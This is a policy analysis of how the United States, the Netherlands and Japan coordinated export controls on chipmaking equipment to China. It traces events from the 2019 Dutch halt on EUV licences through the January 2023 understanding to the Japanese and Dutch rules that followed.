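# US, Dutch and Japanese coordination of semiconductor export controls as a test of fast plurilateral action

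## Chip tools, export licences and how coordination speed is measured

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have tested how fast a few governments can jointly restrict an input to artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. On 27 January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding with the United States on restricting such machines, and both had their own rules in force by September 2023. Further rounds followed, and by late 2026 the three governments were in open dispute. This coordination is plurilateral, meaning that a few chosen states agree among themselves without waiting for a wider body. Here that body is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states decide by consensus which arms and dual-use items (products with both civilian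 and military uses) they should control.

### The machines behind AI chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can control computing power far more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Chips are physical goods that very few firms can make. Officials can count them, keep them from a particular buyer and detect the large data centres that house them. The argument is strongest for systems that need thousands of specialised chips. They acknowledge that it is weaker for small models built for one purpose, some of which could also be dangerous.

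A country that cannot buy chips may try to make them, so governments also restrict chipmaking tools, the machines that make chips on silicon wafers. Legal texts call these tools semiconductor manufacturing equipment. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts the world market for chip equipment at $136.2 billion in 2025. The five biggest suppliers are ASML from the Netherlands; Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from the United States; and Tokyo Electron from Japan.

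A factory builds a chip in layers by repeating a cycle. Deposition tools coat the wafer with a thin film, lithography tools print a circuit pattern with light, and etching tools carve that pattern into the film. Between steps, engineers use inspection tools to find defects and check that each layer is aligned. They label each generation of chip technology, or node, in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer and denser chip. A 7 nm logic chip, the kind that does calculations, goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper that argues for tighter controls.

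Lithography is the hardest step to copy. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which a laser produces by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors. Each machine costs between $150 million and $400 million, and only ASML makes them. The next most advanced are deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which pass 193 nm light through a lens and then a layer of purified water. ASML ships about 90% of these and Nikon of Japan makes nearly all the rest. There are also three older types: "dry" machines, which use the same 193 nm light without the water; krypton fluoride machines; and i-line machines, which were already common in the mid-1980s.

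Chipmakers can use immersion machines to print finer lines than one exposure allows by exposing the most critical layers two to four times and shifting the pattern slightly each time. This technique, called multi-patterning, takes more machine time and spoils more chips. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that a 5 nm process using multi-patterning at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, costs 40 to 50% more than the equivalent at TSMC of Taiwan, with as few as 20% of the chips usable. SMIC still sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without EUV machines. Any government that wants to stop the production of advanced chips therefore has to decide what to do about immersion tools, which also make many ordinary chips.

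The Netherlands and Japan together had more than 99% of the world market in scanners and steppers, the main lithography machines, in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published soon after the January 2023 understanding. For 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the Netherlands 79% of lithography tools and Japan 17%. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, also credits two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, with 96% of the machines that coat wafers with the light-sensitive material on which the scanner prints. The data behind that figure are old. Lin dates them to about 2021, while the Emerging Technology Observatory, which runs the database, dates them to 2019 in its notice *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*.

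American firms are strongest in the other steps. According to CSET, they had 61% of the deposition market in 2024, compared with 15% for Japan, 11% for the Netherlands and 7% for China. In dry etching, the type mostly used for advanced chips, the United States had 59%, Japan 29% and China 11%, with China's share up nine points in five years. Inspection is mainly American too. Global Market Insights, a market-research vendor, estimates that five firms had 78.8% of that market in 2025. Three are American (KLA, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation), and the other two are Lasertec of Japan and ASML.

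These shares explain what Washington needed from each ally. It could stop American firms from selling deposition and etching tools, but Japanese or Dutch firms might then take the lost sales, which is known as backfilling. CSIS judged that China on its own would probably need decades to replace the American machines, but could be running again in as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Those are one think tank's estimates, made before anyone could test them, but they show why a delay of months mattered. In lithography, the United States had almost no sales to stop, but it had some legal reach because ASML's machines contain American parts, such as light sources from Cymer in California. The foreign direct product rule also lets Washington apply its controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology. Using that rule against an ally's leading company is far more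 hostile than asking for the ally's help.

### How an export control works

An export control is a legal rule that certain goods, software or technology may leave a country only with a government licence. It has three parts: a list entry that describes the item, an application from the exporter, and a policy that officials use to decide the application.

The American entry for chipmaking tools, 3B001, describes them in technical detail. In the eCFR, the official online edition of US federal regulations, it covers any lithography scanner or stepper with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes EUV machines. The same paragraph covers a machine at 193 nm or longer only if it can print features of 45 nm or less and its overlay, the error in lining up a new pattern with one already on the wafer, is 1.50 nm or less. Overlay matters because multi-patterning fails if the successive passes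 do not line up.

The test for feature size is a calculation, and nobody has to print anything to apply it:

smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and K is a constant that the regulation sets at 0.25. A modern immersion machine has an aperture of about 1.35, so the formula gives 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm, which meets the 45 nm threshold. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 comes out at about 52 nm and does not. If K were 0.35, the same immersion machine would come out at about 50 nm and would not meet the threshold either. Two governments that both announce a 45 nm threshold can therefore control different machines if they set K differently.

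An exporter whose product fits the entry then applies for a licence, if one is required for the destination. For these scanners, a licence is required for Macau and a group of countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs the system, reviews each application. Several policies may apply to one shipment, and the bureau's *Control Policy* allows a licence only if the application passes all of them.

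Whether an export licence is granted depends mostly on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a special reason to approve, which CSIS calls a ban in practice. Under a presumption of approval, they approve by default. Under case-by-case review, they have no default and consider factors such as the customer and the level of the technology.

Listing an item and refusing a licence are separate decisions. EUV machines were already on the Dutch control list when the Dutch government stopped granting licences to ship them to China in 2019, so the list did not have to change. The difference matters when dating a policy, because governments publish their control lists but may not publish their review policies. CSIS warned in early 2023 that a Dutch move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial might never be published.

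Item controls cover listed machines whichever Chinese factory orders them, while end-use controls can cover even unlisted machines because of where they are going. The US end-use control, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a licence for anything under US jurisdiction if the exporter knows that it will help make chips at a Chinese plant that produces advanced ones. For logic chips, "advanced" means roughly the 16 nm generation or better. According to CSIS, the 2022 rules meant that SMIC's 14 nm plants could expect to be refused licences for every kind of American tool, while its 28 nm plants could keep buying general-purpose machines.

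An end-use control spares the trade in ordinary chips, which Washington said it did not want to stop, but it depends on what the exporter knows and what the buyer declares. A machine delivered to a 28 nm plant can later be used to make more advanced chips, and the American Enterprise Institute reports that SMIC has tested a tool designed for 28 nm chips on 7 nm production. The institute proposes controlling immersion machines by what they can do, with a presumption of denial for the whole of China. This would be harder to evade, but it would require more of the Dutch because ASML would lose a good deal of lawful business, as the proposal admits.

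Allied rules affect how American officials review licence applications. If a foreign-made product does the same job and is not subject to the American requirement, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case instead of applying a presumption of denial. An ally that delays can therefore soften the American control as well as its own.

### Six dates and the alignment lag

A joint restriction has no single start or finish. The table lists six milestones, with dates for a hypothetical case in which the United States wants an ally to stop selling a certain etching tool.

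| Milestone | What happens | Invented date |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Washington asks the ally to restrict the tool | 1 January, year 1 |
| US rule | The American restriction takes effect | 1 October, year 1 |
| Political understanding | The governments agree in principle | 1 February, year 2 |
| Published national rule | The ally prints its legal text, thresholds included | 1 June, year 2 |
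| Entry into force | The ally's exporters now need a licence | 1 September, year 2 |
| End of permitted shipments | The last deliveries under old licences or grace periods stop | 1 January, year 3 |

The same events can give four accurate measures of coordination speed, depending on where the count starts and ends. A minister could count four months from the US rule to the understanding with the ally. A lawyer would count eleven months from the US rule to the ally's rule taking effect. The diplomats who made the first request would count twenty months from that request until the ally's rule bound anyone. A chipmaker in the target country would count fifteen months after the US rule in which it could still take delivery from the ally's firms.

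A single export control rule can have several dates. The United States released its October 2022 controls on the 7th and published them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on the 13th. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) was published there on 25 October 2023 and took effect on 17 November, except for one amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, three days before its publication in the journal, with later compliance dates for some changes. Shipments can also continue lawfully after a rule takes effect. Soon after October 2022, for example, the United States gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year authorisations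 to keep buying American tools for their plants in China.

Outsiders can also date some milestones more easily than others. Governments make first requests in private. The January 2023 understanding has a known date but no public text, and CSIS attributed the silence to fear of Chinese retaliation. Officials told the think tank that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because some details were still open. Months pass before such an understanding becomes a rule because governments must choose thresholds and find a legal power that covers them. The end of permitted shipments is difficult to date because it depends on licences that governments seldom disclose.

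The most dependable measure is the alignment lag, the time between a US rule taking effect and an ally's matching rule taking effect, because both dates are normally public. It leaves out the diplomacy before the US rule and the deliveries after the allied one, so it will often make coordination look faster than it was. It also depends on a judgement about which rules match. An ally may control scanners but not their spare parts or servicing, though the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. The lag is therefore best measured item by item. For EUV machines there was no lag in October 2022, because the Dutch had already been refusing export licences for three years.

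## From the 2019 EUV decision to the January 2023 understanding

### The Dutch halt to EUV licences

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship one EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer that press reports named as SMIC, but it later stopped the sale. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the effort, Washington looked for a way to block the sale on its own. American rules required a licence for a foreign-made product if US-made parts accounted for more than 25% of its value. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found that its US-made parts fell short of that threshold.

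American officials therefore had to ask the Dutch to stop the sale. They held at least four rounds of talks, with some meetings at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. In June 2019 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, his hosts gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and shortly after the visit the Dutch government decided not to renew it. The government announced no ban, and the delay became public only in November, when the Nikkei Asian Review reported it.

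This was about as simple as such a request can be, because it concerned one type of machine from one company and needed no new rule. Persuading the Dutch still took more than half a year, counting only from the embassy meetings.

The 2019 decision also left some bitterness. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, reports that a senior American official told Dutch diplomats that good allies do not sell such equipment to China. The official added that ASML depended on American components and that Washington could restrict their export to the Netherlands. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, later complained that American companies had stepped in after 2019 to replace ASML's sales in China. He probably meant that American toolmakers kept selling in China while ASML gave up selling its best product there, since no American firm competes with ASML in EUV machines. ASML kept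 shipping older machines to China and expected its sales there to grow in 2020.

### From a 2021 recommendation to a dated request

The idea of a three-country arrangement appeared in print in early 2021. The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for exports of EUV and immersion lithography machines to China. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) extended this to specialised components such as light sources and mirrors. The commissioners expected that China would struggle to build plants for chips at 16 nm and below and would find it harder to repair the machines it already had.

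The commission also noted that many allies had no legal power to control an item on their own and relied on the Wassenaar Arrangement or the European Union to decide. It urged Washington to press them to pass the necessary laws. It proposed that the State and Commerce Departments first align the allies on lithography. The United States could then consider controls on further tools, depending partly on whether the Dutch and Japanese had agreed. The Biden administration reversed this order in October 2022 by controlling American tools before it had aligned the allies.

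It is harder to establish when the administration first asked the allies. ISDP (2023), a research institute in Stockholm, writes that the administration had been seeking partners for some time after the commission's report. *Silicon Curtain* (Fischer 2023), a case study from ETH Zurich, says the United States proposed a chip alliance with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in 2021, partly to coordinate export controls. The prospective members hesitated because they feared Chinese retaliation and complaints from their own industries. Neither account describes a specific request about chipmaking tools.

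The earliest request that can be dated came in the spring of 2022. Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, visited the Netherlands and Belgium in late May and early June and raised a ban on immersion machines, according to Bloomberg's *US Wants Dutch Supplier to Stop Selling Chipmaking Gear to China* (2022). Graves also met Wennink at ASML's headquarters. Dassen, a Dutch member of parliament for Volt, later asked the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, whether Graves had made the request to her on 1 June. In her written reply, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over de nieuwe Amerikaanse wet*, Schreinemacher (2022) declined to discuss the content of the conversation because it was confidential, but did not deny that it had taken place.

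The request reached the Dutch by 1 June 2022 at the latest, and probably earlier. An ASML spokeswoman told Bloomberg in July that the discussion was "not new", and van Gerven (2022), writing in the Dutch trade press, thought the request should surprise nobody, given what the commission had recommended the year before. The evidence for Japan is even vaguer. *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2023) reported only that Washington had been pressing both countries well before October 2022. The January understanding therefore came at least 240 days after the request to the Dutch, more than twice the 112 days between the American rule and the understanding.

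The Dutch had clear reasons to hold back, and by July they had agreed to nothing. Customers in China, including foreign-owned ones, accounted for 14.7% of ASML's revenue in 2021. Wennink considered the technology too mature to be worth banning. Rutte said in June that he opposed reconsidering trade relations with China.

### The chip-tool part of the October 2022 rule

The rule of 7 October 2022 changed both the aim and the reach of American policy. Earlier administrations had tried to keep China a couple of generations behind, an approach that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called a "sliding scale". Sullivan now wanted as large a lead as possible. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls the rule the most expansive export control action in decades.

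For chipmaking, officials first had to define an advanced chip. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release of that day, gives three thresholds:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, if they use the newer, non-flat transistor designs
- DRAM, the short-term memory in computers, at 18 nm half-pitch or less (half the distance between repeating features)
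- NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more

The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), then restricts the tools for making such chips in several overlapping ways. A new list entry, 3B090, covers 11 types of machine that chipmakers use only for advanced production. Exporters need a licence to send one to any buyer in China, except for shipments by or to the US government. The end-use control described earlier covers all other equipment bound for plants that make chips beyond the thresholds. Both controls took effect on 7 October. The bureau also restricted parts and materials for building chipmaking tools in China, so that Chinese firms could not easily copy the restricted machines.

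Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants face a presumption of denial. Plants in China owned by companies from the United States or a list of friendly countries get case-by-case review, which protected the large South Korean and Taiwanese factories there. Companies seldom apply for licences they know they will be refused, and the bureau expected only about 50 more applications a year for the listed machines and 25 for the end-use control.

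The third element, in force from 12 October, required "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, to obtain a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even if the goods involved had no American content. Support includes shipping a machine, arranging its delivery and servicing it. An American engineer working for a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker therefore could not calibrate a machine in an advanced Chinese plant without a US licence. This part of the rule affected the allied toolmakers most directly, and it surprised many people. The bureau based it on an older power to stop Americans from helping foreign weapons programmes, reasoning that advanced chips could be used in missiles or nuclear weapons research.

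The bureau issued the rule without the usual prior public comment, citing urgency, and took comments afterwards until 12 December. It described the tool controls as unilateral and promised to replace them with multilateral ones if an international regime adopted controls on the same items.

### Why Washington moved first and alone

In their CSIS analysis of the understanding, Gregory Allen and Emily Benson give two reasons why the United States acted before its allies were ready. Chinese companies expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, so each month of negotiation gave them time to get more machines. The United States also wanted to prove that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself.

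Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a similar account three weeks after the rule at a public think tank event, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He said that allies kept asking the United States to show that it had "skin in the game", and called the rule a "down payment". But when the host asked why it had to be October, Estevez said that the rule was very complex, officials had worked on it for a long time, and it was ready. Fischer adds that Washington had no suitable forum for negotiations, because the Wassenaar Arrangement requires consensus and includes Russia.

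Preventing stockpiling is a weaker argument for acting alone than it looks. An American rule reduced Chinese firms' hoarding of American deposition and etching tools, but it could not stop them from hoarding Dutch and Japanese lithography machines, which mattered at least as much. It also gave every Chinese buyer reason to expect that those machines would probably be restricted next, which may well have encouraged firms to stockpile them.

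The main danger was backfilling, in which Dutch and Japanese firms would replace American suppliers in China. These firms had mostly stayed out of the categories that American firms dominated, because developing a rival machine would cost billions of dollars and win little business. Once American firms had to leave the Chinese market, a Japanese company might find the investment worthwhile, and might later use the same machine to beat its American competitors elsewhere. The United States would then have given up revenue and created stronger rivals while barely slowing China.

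Officials had limited this risk by choosing their targets carefully. Estevez said that only the United States made the 11 listed types of machine, so a competitor would need time to develop them, and he expected an agreement before that happened. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that getting allies to join could take up to nine months. By the CSIS estimate, China would need a year or two to recover with allied help, so nine months left a small margin.

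Whether the United States properly consulted its allies depends on what counts as consultation. The Commerce Department said that it had briefed and consulted them, and Estevez insisted that nobody was surprised. *Towards a Chip-Alliance?* (Bruni and Carrozza 2023), a Peace Research Institute Oslo commentary, records complaints that the United States had consulted neither companies nor allies beforehand. The Diplomat (2023) gives the most plausible account, that Washington had courted its allies for months but failed to win their agreement before it published the rule. The Americans' explanations of their plans were also not always clear. Schreinemacher told parliament in November that it had long been unclear, including to the Americans themselves, who the measures applied to.

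### The talks up to 27 January 2023

The United States wanted the allies to stop their companies from selling China replacements for the American machines it could no longer buy, and to keep their own advanced lithography machines out of China. People with knowledge of the understanding later confirmed to CSIS that it covered both. In October, Estevez had described the goal as matching controls on tools designed for chips at 14 nm and below and for the equivalent memory chips. He conceded that manufacturers could also push older tools to that level, but said they could not do so at scale. His concession left much room for argument about immersion machines.

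Like the United States, the Netherlands and Japan feared losing business to foreign competitors if they left the Chinese market. Japan's Tokyo Electron earned about a quarter of its revenue in China, according to Fischer, and Bruni and Carrozza cite an estimate that China accounted for about a third of sales of Japanese-made chip equipment. The Japanese government reportedly wanted controls strict enough to send Beijing a message but loose enough to let its companies keep trading. It consulted industry on what it could viably restrict and watched what the European Union and South Korea would do. Both the Dutch and Japanese governments also worried about Chinese retaliation and whether their existing laws allowed such controls.

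The Dutch also worried about looking as if they were taking orders. Schreinemacher said repeatedly that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one-to-one. Micky Adriaansens, the economics minister, said that the country had its own economic interests and wanted something substantial in return. CEPA estimated that ASML might lose up to $1.9 billion in sales.

Parliament forced some of this into the open. In mid-November a high-level American delegation visited The Hague and then Brussels, and on 22 November Koekkoek, also of Volt, questioned Schreinemacher about it. The record of that session, Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, shows that members of parliament were already speaking openly of three-way talks with Japan and the United States. Koekkoek doubted that the Netherlands could hold its own in such talks and wanted the European Union to negotiate as one bloc. Schreinemacher replied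 that export control was a national power. If the Dutch put the matter "in a basket" with other European interests, she said, Europe might trade away ASML's DUV technology in a deal with Washington. She preferred European backing but was willing to go first without it. Her decision not to negotiate through the EU kept the number of governments in the talks small, which must have saved time.

Hammelburg, of the liberal party D66, objected that he had to learn the government's position from a newspaper interview. The minister answered that she could say little in public about talks with allies and pointed to a closed briefing. On 1 December the cabinet sent parliament a letter about its general approach, and on 8 December it held the briefing. On 12 December the financial daily *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported an agreement.

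The December reports make the date of the understanding less certain than it seems. The National Law Review relays a Bloomberg report that both allies had agreed to bar machines capable of making chips at 14 nm or better, but notes that Sullivan confirmed only that discussions had taken place. On 20 December, Schreinemacher and Hoekstra (2022), in *Beantwoording vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma*, told parliament that no policy change was at issue "at this moment". That could be true even if negotiators had already agreed in principle, because policy would change only with a new rule. If the allies had agreed by 12 December, reaching agreement took 66 days rather than 112. But after meeting Biden at the White House on 17 January, Rutte reported only "gradual progress" on aligning the two countries' restrictions, which counts against a December agreement.

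In December the United States added Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading maker of lithography machines, to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. CSIS thinks the listing probably reassured the Dutch and Japanese, because it made it harder for the most obvious Chinese competitor to take their customers.

Biden met the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, in the same month that he met Rutte. On Friday 27 January, Dutch and Japanese officials were in Washington for talks led by Sullivan. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that evening that they had reached an agreement. The Dutch would stop ASML from selling at least some immersion machines to China, and Japan would set similar limits on Nikon. There would be no public announcement, and putting the restrictions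 into law could take months. *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023) reports that the White House thanked the officials for coming but would not say whether there was a deal. Two days later ASML said that it knew no details.

On the day of the agreement, Rutte said the subject was so sensitive that his government would communicate about it only "in a very limited way". Officials preferred the word "understanding" because significant details were still open. According to Fischer, the governments probably still had to settle which machines to restrict, and whether to stop their own citizens from supporting advanced chipmaking in China, as the Americans had done. The looser word also let each allied government present its eventual rule as its own decision and gave China no joint text to retaliate against, though no official is on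 record giving these as reasons. But it left parliament and industry unable to examine what their governments had promised.

### Persuasion and pressure

Officially, the United States argued that its allies faced the same threat it did. When a reporter asked Estevez how he would convince them to accept commercial losses without compensation, he replied that China's military advances and human rights abuses endangered them too, and that the United States would share its intelligence, much of which they had already seen. Sharing intelligence had worked with Rutte in 2019.

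The Dutch government adopted its own security reasoning. Its chip technology policy had three aims: to prevent undesirable end uses such as weapons, to avoid strategic dependence on others, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Schreinemacher told parliament that any new restriction would be a step for Dutch national security, not towards the United States. Still, only the first aim closely resembles the American argument, and a government that cares about technological leadership has reason to protect ASML's income as well as its secrets. Fischer finds that the allies saw China differently from Washington. Europeans saw Russia as by far the greater danger. Japan, with China next door and tension rising over Taiwan, was closer to the American view, but China was also its largest trading partner.

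The foreign direct product rule gave the United States leverage beyond its arguments. In 2019 Washington had failed to find a legal way to block one EUV machine because the test measured the value of American parts. The foreign direct product rule does not depend on that share, so it can reach a machine with very little American content. The Trump administration had used it to cut Huawei off from chips made abroad. The October 2022 rule extended it to advanced chips and supercomputers but, as Swanson notes, not to the machines that make chips. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers therefore remained largely free to sell, though the United States could still threaten to extend the rule to their machines.

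Estevez called the rule "a tool in the toolbox", said it should be used sparingly, and confirmed that countries with similar controls of their own would be exempt. The United States had already offered the same exemption to allies that joined its controls on Russia. An ally could thus write its own rule or risk having an American one applied to its companies. When asked whether he had given allies such a choice before October, Estevez refused to give details and denied that the talks were coercive. He also said some governments liked the United States to be "the bad guy" because it gave them an excuse at home.

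CEPA reports that Washington threatened to block sales to China of equipment containing even the smallest amount of American technology if governments held out. Fischer says the war in Ukraine and the tension over Taiwan had given Washington considerable leverage by making European and Asian allies more dependent on American protection, but that it is unclear whether or how Washington used this leverage in the talks. A later remark by Dick Schoof, who succeeded Rutte as prime minister, supports CEPA's harsher account. He said in January 2025 that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). In the same interview, he described the Netherlands and the United States as aligned on China.

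Both were probably true. The Dutch very likely had ASML's dependence on American light sources in mind, whether or not Washington made the threat explicit. But Washington had good reason not to use the rule against ASML or Tokyo Electron. Doing so would have encouraged them to design American parts out of their machines, which would have weakened the rule for future use. Estevez acknowledged the problem and said that it would disappear if allies adopted controls themselves. The Americans needed the allies' consent more than their leverage suggests, which helps to explain why they accepted an understanding that left so much open.

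### How far the gamble paid off

Allen and Benson describe the decision to move first as a major diplomatic gamble that succeeded in January 2023. This is mostly right as an account of the diplomacy. The two allies that mattered most agreed in principle within 112 days, well inside Raimondo's nine months and before any Dutch or Japanese company had time to develop a substitute for the 11 listed machines.

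The short-term risk was smaller than the word "gamble" implies, because the Americans had picked machines without foreign competitors and could still fall back on the foreign direct product rule. Serious losses would have come only if the allies had held out for a year or more. It is also impossible to know whether moving first caused the agreement. The Dutch had resisted the American request in the summer of 2022 and accepted at least part of it after the October rule, which fits the argument about sharing costs. But meetings with Biden, pressure of uncertain strength, and a war that made Europe more reliant on the United States could each have changed the Dutch position during the same months.

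Allen and Benson declared victory too early on the larger bet, which was on keeping advanced chipmaking out of China. They wrote before either ally had published a rule, and the January talks in Washington had not themselves changed what ASML and Nikon could legally sell to China. Benson herself told Swanson that the three countries' restrictions might take months or years to mirror one another. In 2026 the American Enterprise Institute was still complaining that immersion machines did not face the same restrictions as EUV machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the report of an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that country-wide controls had kept only the most advanced tools from China, while the big toolmakers went on supplying vast quantities of highly capable equipment. Neither body is neutral, since the institute argues for tighter controls and the committee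 exists to investigate China's ruling party. Their evidence shows how much depended on thresholds and licence policies that nobody had settled in January 2023, but it does not show that waiting for the allies would have worked better.

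## How Japan and the Netherlands turned the understanding into law in 2023

After the January understanding, Japan and the Netherlands each had to write a binding rule of their own. A single minister in each country already had the power to add machines to the control list. Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023, 289 days after the American one, and the Dutch rule on 1 September, after 329 days. There had been reason to expect a longer wait, because ASML believed that the Dutch parliament would have to pass new laws, according to Allen and Benson of CSIS, and the US commission on AI had warned in 2021 that many allies could not control an item on their own.

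### Japan's ordinance

Japanese export control law has three layers. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 requires licences for certain technologies (Article 25) and goods (Article 48). A cabinet order then lists broad categories of goods, and an ordinance from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sets out the detailed specifications. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) explains that the cabinet order already had a category for equipment that makes or tests semiconductors. METI therefore only had to amend its own ordinance. The amendment raised the number of chipmaking-tool categories that need a licence from 10 to 33.

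Earlier American pressure had helped to shape this system. In 1987 US intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine was supplying milling machines to the Soviet submarine programme. Japan responded by making major amendments to the 1949 act (CSIS, 2025) and creating the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a non-governmental body that supports the export control system.

METI published its draft on 31 March, 63 days after the understanding, and took public comments until 29 April. CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) summarises the draft and the press conference at which the minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, presented it. Nishimura said Japan wanted to keep 23 types of equipment from military use. Asked whether the measure targeted China, he replied that it covered every destination, differed from the American rule and did not follow it. He added that the measure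 was not an embargo and that Japan might approve a sale if it saw no risk of military use.

The licensing procedure does distinguish between destinations. Exporters can use general bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, for 42 countries and territories. Nishimura said that exporters would need individual licences for about 160 others, including China. According to CISTEC, METI drew up the list of 42 by starting with the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, removing Russia and Japan itself, and adding Taiwan and Singapore. Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* describes all 42 as part of the Arrangement, but Taiwan and Singapore are not members. Nakagawa and colleagues found one more option for China in the draft, a special bulk licence for repeated sales to a customer with whom the exporter has a continuing relationship.

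CISTEC welcomed the draft as a first step towards controls among the few countries that possess a technology, an approach a government advisory panel had recommended in 2021. But in its general comments, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見（その１）* (2023), it complained that because the United States had acted first, Japan and the Netherlands had to spend their energy denying that they were following it, while American companies felt that Japanese and Dutch competitors were taking their market. CISTEC asked the governments to settle the details beforehand next time and announce their rules together, as the G7 countries had done with their sanctions on Russia. It also pointed out that the technology for "advanced" chips was already five or six years old and that companies had been selling the listed machines worldwide without licences, so the rule could disrupt existing business.

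A second set of comments, CISTEC's *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見（その２）* (2023), shows why a technical rule benefits from public review. One draft entry covered multi-chamber machines that use a dry process to remove oxides or contaminants from a surface. CISTEC objected that makers of ordinary chips also do this, and that even some machines for cutting up finished wafers have chambers that can do it, so the entry would have covered many machines unrelated to advanced chips.

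METI issued the final ordinance on 23 May, 24 days after comments closed, and it still listed 23 items. Caixin's *Japan Chip Export Curbs to Take Effect in July* (2023), which carries a Nikkei Asia report, describes the two months before the ordinance took effect as a public awareness period. The following year, METI revised thresholds and other details in seven entries, including the cleaning entry, according to its *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024).

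### The Dutch order

The Dutch government announced its plan before Japan did but put it into law later. The plan appeared in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), a letter Schreinemacher sent to parliament on 8 March. She wrote that new technology and the geopolitical situation made wider controls necessary, and that talks with international partners had led to the same conclusion. She did not mention the United States, Japan or China. She called the choice of machines "surgical", limited to fields where the Netherlands had a unique and leading position, such as the most advanced immersion lithography and deposition. The government would also propose the controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, though she saw little chance of consensus there. She hoped to publish the order before the summer.

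The Dutch security argument predated the understanding. In October 2020 an internal defence ministry memo concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The same memo, which CSIS quotes, noted that the United States had made "an emphatic appeal" to the Netherlands not to export EUV technology to China. The Dutch therefore had their own security reasons, but they had not reached them independently of American pressure.

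Allen and Benson had expected the Dutch to use Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, under which a member state can require a licence for an unlisted item that may help someone develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles to carry them. American officials had stressed that China used supercomputers to develop such weapons, and Allen and Benson thought this was partly to remind the Dutch of Article 4. Schreinemacher instead used Article 9, which lets a member state control unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security or human rights. A Dutch decree already allowed the trade minister to do this by ministerial order so, as Allen and Benson had said, the government did not need a vote in parliament.

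Under Article 4, whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what it is for, while an Article 9 list covers a machine whoever buys it. Using Article 9 also meant the government did not have to tie ASML's customers to Chinese nuclear weapons, which probably suited ministers who did not want to name China. In the explanatory note to the order, Schreinemacher mentions several risks besides weapons of mass destruction, including advanced conventional weapons and unspecified long-term effects on the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

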